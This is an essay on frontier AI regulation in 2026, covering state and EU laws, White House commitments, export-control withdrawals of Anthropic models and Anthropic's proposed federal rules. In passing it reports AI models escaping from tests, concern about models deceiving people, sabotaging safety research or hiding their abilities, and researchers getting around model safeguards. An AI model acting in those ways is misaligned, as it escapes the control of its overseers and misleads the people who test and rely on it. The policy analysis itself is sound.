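*Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, includes a statement from Anthropic that it was the first AI lab to support the bill. An audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework or falsely describe its compliance. But the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company that promised very little could pass easily.

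California and Illinois also prevent cities from going further. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has reserved AI regulation to the state. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot set its own rules on catastrophic AI risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, did on recombinant DNA.

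### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also apply them to smaller models. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and about 15 more above the European one. Companies often keep the amount of computation they use secret, so the true numbers may be higher.

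The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

The code comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring companies to withhold a model. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, as companies do in California, but must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts.

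Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than the loss from a delay costing $300 million. But the power covers only the European market, so the company could still sell the model in the United States.

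CSIS observed that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that a different company might have released it. The European Commission's powers began four months later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
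| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
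| Power to keep a dangerous model off the market | None | None | None | Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |

### The first alleged breach

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for extra safeguards at the model's "High" cybersecurity rating, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

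OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said this phrase, which came from the safety report published with the model, was meant to clarify "ambiguous" wording in the framework. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked this autonomy. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

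The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world on measures of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn’t look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

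California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December he had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack but had announced no penalty over the release. So there is still no ruling on which reading of the framework is right.

SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so an honest misreading of its framework might not protect OpenAI. Courts often interpret unclear insurance policies against the insurer. If they treated frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write clearly, whereas accepting any plausible reading a company offered would reward vagueness. A court would also have to decide how to count violations, since a single release might be one breach or many.

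### How much do the frameworks promise?

The best evidence on what the frameworks contain is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

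Many of the promises would be hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that promised only to consider a pause could decide against one without breaking that promise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. It was also unclear who could veto a release.

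The scores should be read with some caution because they rate the companies' documents, not their conduct. The researchers accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They published in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so some companies may have improved their documents since. But the act does not require more precise language, and what counts as a violation remains "legally unclear", according to the study.

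California still has to decide how much detail to expect from companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, lists this among the main unsettled questions, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, then checks what they say. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

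SB 53 is weaker on checking whether companies comply. Officials receive reports from companies and whistleblowers, but the law gives them no right to inspect a laboratory or test a model. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The state's emergency services office must publish its first summary of incidents in January 2027, without naming the companies.

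### One company, two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI now also has a legal compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's compliance framework follows the subjects in the act, explaining how the company tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, assesses the risk of losing control of a model, protects its weights and responds to incidents. The scaling policy contains most of what would matter for a decision to hold back a model: the two situations in which Anthropic says it would delay one, its recommendations for the whole industry, and the goals on its safety roadmap. Broadly, the act made the promises about testing and security binding but left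 those about slowing down voluntary.

The separation may not hold up. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a prosecutor could argue that the scaling policy qualifies whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the act refers to one published framework, and that the company has clearly identified which one. The ban on misleading statements is easier to apply because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so even if a company is free to drop a voluntary promise, it can't claim to be keeping a promise it has dropped.

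There is good reason to expect companies to promise less when their promises are enforceable. A company gains little legally by putting an ambitious promise in its compliance framework, and it could later be punished for breaking it. Indiana's Supreme Court had a similar worry in the Wal-Mart case. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause.

However, the timing is weak evidence that SB 53 led companies to promise less about pausing. Anthropic blamed competition for the withdrawal, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all written exceptions into their policies for cases where rivals were less careful before the law passed. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments before it came into force. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to have worried any of them much. The law better explains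 why companies now keep two documents.

If a company keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from its legally enforceable one, it can set itself a difficult goal in the voluntary policy without risking a fine if it falls short. But customers, employees and journalists may not realise which promises the state can enforce, and the voluntary policy is likely to be the more impressive of the two.

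Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting a minimum for what the binding text must contain. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A legislature could require many of these existing practices without inventing new ones. Ziosi and colleagues stress the risk that, because AI changes so fast, an early rule may entrench a practice that doesn't work. New York's law may be a sensible compromise, because it lets officials add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

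### A safe harbour that never opened

A legislature can also reward companies for adopting a practice instead of punishing them for breaking a promise, but SB 53 offers no such reward. Its duties add to those in other laws, so a developer that follows its framework can still be liable for negligence.

Colorado tried the other approach in its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that followed the law's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. The law also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations and followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one published by NIST. The defence gave companies a legal reason to adopt a voluntary framework without requiring them to do so.

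Colorado lawmakers postponed the start date from February to June 2026, then repealed the original scheme, including its safe harbour, before it took effect. No company used the safe harbour, so there is no evidence from Colorado on whether legal protection would have led companies to take more care or only to keep better paperwork.

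## Can government agreements and executive orders make restraint last?

Legislatures can take years to pass a law like SB 53, and Congress has not yet passed one for frontier AI. American officials have mostly used quicker methods. They have asked AI companies for voluntary promises, bargained with OpenAI over its corporate structure and, in June 2026, used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

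### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended to follow it until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

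*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the 16 companies kept their commitments. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

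OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4%. This is surprising, because a company that wants such reports would want to advertise the reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

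A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The first companies to sign may already have been doing much of what they promised, so a high score does not show that the White House changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues think the main design flaw was that nobody had to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were meeting them. The commitments did not cover whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, so none of the 30 questions covers it either.

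President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises. The promises outlasted the order, which had legal force, because they had never depended on the government to enforce them. For the same reason, a company that broke one risked only criticism, and only if somebody noticed. The testing agreements were more useful. The Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its priorities, but its staff kept testing models from both companies.

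### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump obtained promises of his own in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term he wants the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had escaped from tests.

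According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Companies should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

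Trump compared the document to "a constitution", called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei told reporters the document was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so anyone scoring the six signatories would again depend on what those companies chose to publish. The accord also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, so a developer could go through all four layers, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway.

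Over the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI took the clearest steps by letting in outside evaluators. But both had promised to do so about two weeks before the signing, so the accord probably did little to bring this about, though it may have made the promises harder to drop. Anthropic's training delay and its pause on new releases went well beyond anything in the accord.

### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

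A year earlier, OpenAI had accepted stricter terms from officials who could have challenged its plans. The company wanted to restructure its for-profit business to raise money more easily. Its nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states can go to court to protect a charity's assets. In October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

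Under these terms, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order the company to take precautions, including halting the release of a model it could otherwise release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board.

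The committee therefore has the power to withhold a model, which no outside evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic has. But it is free not to use that power, because the terms specify no dangerous capability that would oblige it to act. The terms mention halting releases but not training runs, though an order to take precautions might cover training too. The committee's members are also directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, so they are not outsiders the way a government inspector would be. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

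OpenAI would find these terms much harder to abandon than the accord. It must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance, and they could sue if it broke the terms. No president can release it from them. But Jennings and Bonta had this leverage only because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, and they have no similar leverage over Google or Meta. Now that the restructuring is complete, they would have to rely on litigation, which is slower than refusing consent. Bonta has shown that he is willing to sue OpenAI, although his November case relies on consumer protection and nuisance law.

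### The June order and the forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly disclaimed any licensing or clearance requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The department can use such a letter to require a single company to get a licence to export a particular product, without first publishing a rule. This one covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and came after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. Under export law, giving a foreign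 citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, and an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. That is probably why Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone three days after Fable 5's launch. They returned on 1 July.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The company thought such vetting should not become "the long-term default", but considered cooperation the best way to a wider release. The government had just shown what could happen to a company that released first, so OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the restriction as a sign that the government had not simply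 singled out Anthropic.

### Is this licensing?

Critics with very different politics saw the government's approach as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the new framework as voluntary "in name only". Any developer with a very capable model now has to consider whether the government will let the model go on sale, which is the main practical effect of a licence.

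But an applicant for a licence usually knows what it has to prove. A drug company can read the FDA's requirements before it starts a trial, and the agency has to explain why if it rejects the drug. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to pass. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June withdrawal the worst version of licensing, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact.

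The legal basis is also narrow. Just Security argued that the June order could not have created a compulsory licence, because the president would have needed authority from Congress and the courts would quickly have blocked a scheme without it. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by using an export control statute that Congress passed in 2018. Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, which gives companies another reason to comply. But the statute is meant to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign citizens, so although officials can use it to drive a model off the market, as they did in June, it is poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model or letting its American staff use one.

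A later administration could easily drop all of this. A president can revoke the June order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's, and the Commerce Department can stop sending letters. The department has already abandoned one set of controls on model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, days before most companies would have had to comply. Since the 2018 statute would remain, any president could impose new restrictions just as easily, and the government's power to remove a model may last for decades. But nobody can count on a particular restriction to outlast the officials who imposed it, and the one on Anthropic lasted 19 days.

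Acting against one company at a time also creates the problem from the two-firm game. While Anthropic's best models were unavailable, its rivals could keep selling theirs. The limit on GPT-5.6 reduced this advantage, but it came two weeks later and affected only one rival. A published rule would have applied to every company from the start.

### What Anthropic wants Congress to require

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wanted Congress to define that power. In June, Amodei proposed a federal law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had until then supported laws that mainly required transparency, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write more specific rules. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had convinced him that the danger was now clear. He wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat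 like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers.

Under this proposal, a government agency or an authorised private body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a release, but only because of one of these dangers and with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

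In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that went further than the June proposal, which dealt with releases. They would also let the government stop a company from training a model. Parekh (2026) calls this "something close to a license to train" in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The table compares the principles with what Anthropic was doing by early December.

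| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports and has disclosed hacking by its models |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed third party, with a government power to block release or training | Invited METR to assess it, but gave no outsider the power to block a model |
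| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors | Has admitted teams from METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit | A wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed one pretraining run and paused general releases, without publishing a threshold |

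Anthropic comes closest to following its own proposal in its use of embedded evaluators. But METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this to pressure from investors on AI companies to keep pace. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait. Competition is also a respectable reason for the difference. If American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a company that waited 90 days on its own could lose most of its lead with each new model. A law would make its rivals wait too, so Anthropic can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. But its short experiment will reveal little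 about how a company would cope with the longer wait.

Even the short wait should show whether the rule can separate safety work from work that makes models more capable. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Some safety research, such as finding better ways to detect errors in a model's reasoning, could also make the next model more capable. Anthropic currently decides which projects to allow, but a regulator would need a definition of safety work that companies could not stretch. Anthropic could help by publishing the difficult cases.

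Pacing the frontier is harder to measure. In September, Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or blocking models that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. They do have that advantage, but an inspector could check a limit on computing power much more easily. Tests of dangerous capabilities often give ambiguous results, and there is no agreed measure of whether safety has kept up. Anthropic reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Constantin reports that over 100 more of its technical staff are moving to safety and security work. These figures are signs of effort, but they don't measure how many serious flaws remain.

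By contrast, Altman and Brockman's November essay on limiting AI's capabilities proposes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement, as Parekh points out.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

As of early December 2026, none of the main federal proposals on frontier AI had become law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and take steps to address them. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

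On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's main requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and vary with the size of the developer. These resemble the duties that California and Illinois already impose, but the bill would make them uniform across the country to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

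Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to go further by imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

An earlier attempt to override state AI laws offered no federal safety rules in return. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, but the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to one. That December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept passing AI laws, since a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

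Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This concern is reasonable for AI in general but weaker for frontier safety, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a company could meet all three with much the same documents. Mowshowitz would accept some federal override of state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling, but on frontier models he would accept it only for the specific points that a federal law covers. A three-year bar on state laws would last for several generations of models. If an accident exposed a gap in the federal rules during that time, the states could not fill it, and companies would be free to do the minimum until Congress acted.

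Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when all the pending bills lapse. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress. They would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Trump says AI companies should police themselves, but he has wanted to curb state AI laws for more than a year, so pre-empting those laws is probably the most valuable thing Democrats could offer him. Amodei wants Democrats to get a federal law without giving up much of the states' power. If they hold out for that and Trump refuses, the state laws will stay in force and a federal power to stop a training run may have to wait for another president.

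## What are the arguments against making such decisions binding?

Some opponents of a federal power to stop training runs object only to its details. Others think companies' safety decisions should not become rules at all, even when the decisions were sensible at the time.

### The company may be wrong, or selling something

A company that holds back a model knows far more about it than outsiders do, and calling the model dangerous also advertises its power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes another sceptic's complaint about Mythos Preview: "we have this powerful model, but you can’t evaluate it yourself". A legislature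 that copied such a decision might be writing into law a choice that was made to promote the company's product.

Outsiders can check some of these claims, however. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence on Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal, but some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

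The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but Epoch had confirmed only half of Anthropic's claim.

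Some of the data also came from interested parties. Anthropic ran one of the benchmarks itself, and a security company with early access supplied another, whose details Epoch could not confirm. The British government's AI Security Institute is more independent, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. A body like this, with access to the model and nothing to gain from the result, is the best candidate to verify a claim before it becomes a rule. It could settle the open question by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws each one found.

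Before a company's safety decision becomes a rule that binds its rivals, outsiders need to confirm the assessment behind it. The company can't wait for that confirmation before it acts. Its own assessment should be enough to justify temporarily restricting its own model, because a mistake does fairly little harm and the company bears much of it.

### A rule may outlive its reasons

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For this reason, he feared that early AI laws would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements".

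The benchmarks in Epoch's review show how quickly a threshold can become outdated. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, was built from competitions that were recent in 2024. Two years later, Mythos Preview could do almost all of the tasks. A law that defined dangerous models by a high Cybench score would soon have covered most frontier models, without distinguishing the most dangerous from the rest.

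Thresholds based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2027, far below the threshold in California's SB 53.

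One remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This does not guarantee that lawmakers will drop an old rule. The Price-Anderson Act on nuclear liability originally had a ten-year limit, but Congress has renewed it several times, most recently for 40 years. A sunset clause can also end a good rule, because if Congress is deadlocked when the rule is due to expire, it lapses regardless of the evidence for keeping it. Developers that expect this may put off complying.

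Scheduled review is safer because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to report every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can itself amend the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, which is faster. NIH had similar freedom with its recombinant DNA guidelines and loosened them repeatedly as evidence came in.

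Lawmakers can also specify a result and leave the method to the company. In 2017, American aviation regulators replaced many detailed design rules for small aeroplanes with standards for how safely the aircraft had to perform. An AI law could require a developer to keep its model weights safe from a well-funded criminal gang, without naming specific locks or software. Inspectors could check this by hiring experts to try to steal the weights. This approach works less well for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, because nobody has a reliable test for that.

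Regulators could check whether a threshold was out of date by comparing which models it covered with the results of independent tests for dangerous abilities. If a model below the threshold matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, the threshold would be in the wrong place.

### The leaders may write rules that only they can afford

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the leading AI companies want protection from competitors. He said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption from competition law were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He stressed that this was his personal opinion.

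A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose any developer must spend $10 million a year to write a safety framework, test its models and pay auditors. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Something similar happened with Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% soon after the law took effect in 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

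The usual answer is to exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the $10 million in the example would be less than 2% of any covered company's revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. If its model helped someone shut down a hospital, patients would suffer the same harm as if a large company had built it.

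A sensible compromise would exempt small developers from most of the paperwork but not from tests of a model that may be very dangerous. The government could pay for those tests, and it should publish the rules. In August, smaller developers were unhappy that the Trump administration was keeping its framework for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). When the rules are private, a small developer may have to guess what officials want, while a large company with lobbyists in Washington can probably find out.

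SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it discourages newcomers. Signs of harm would include new developers staying out of the market, existing ones holding their revenue just under $500 million, or leading companies lobbying against cheaper compliance for small rivals.

### Someone less careful may take the lead

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that pausing would let the least careful developers set the pace. The same objection applies to a national rule, because American rules can't stop a Chinese developer from training a model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

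In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the leading American models by some months. Nobody can give an exact figure, because the gap varies by ability and the leading companies keep some models private. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation.

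The United States also restricts China's access to the advanced chips used to train frontier models. Chinese companies had got round this by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Congress may tighten the controls further, and lawmakers were still debating this in early December. In July, three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

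These facts suggest that a short American pause would be less risky than the objection implies. If the lead is six months, a six-week delay uses up at most a quarter of it. The loss may be smaller, because foreign developers cannot distil a model that stays private. This reasoning does not apply to a pause of several years, which would outlast the lead.

Supporters of slowing down disagree about how to do it. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligent AI safely would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei says little about international agreements in his November essay, and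 Lifland infers that he expects a domestic slowdown to be enough. Amodei also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland's plan would be worse than Amodei's if China used the pause to catch up, but better if alignment turned out to need more time than the American lead allows.

Anthropic forecast that many rivals would match Mythos Preview by the middle of 2027. If no Chinese or open-weight model is as good at building attacks by then, the case for longer American pauses will be stronger.

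### A government may abuse the power

A government that can stop a release for safety reasons can also stop one to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives grounds for this worry. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

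Anthropic went to court over two such designations, made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic had chosen to restrict how customers could use its model, and suffered for it. An official with a general power to block models could have done the company much more harm.

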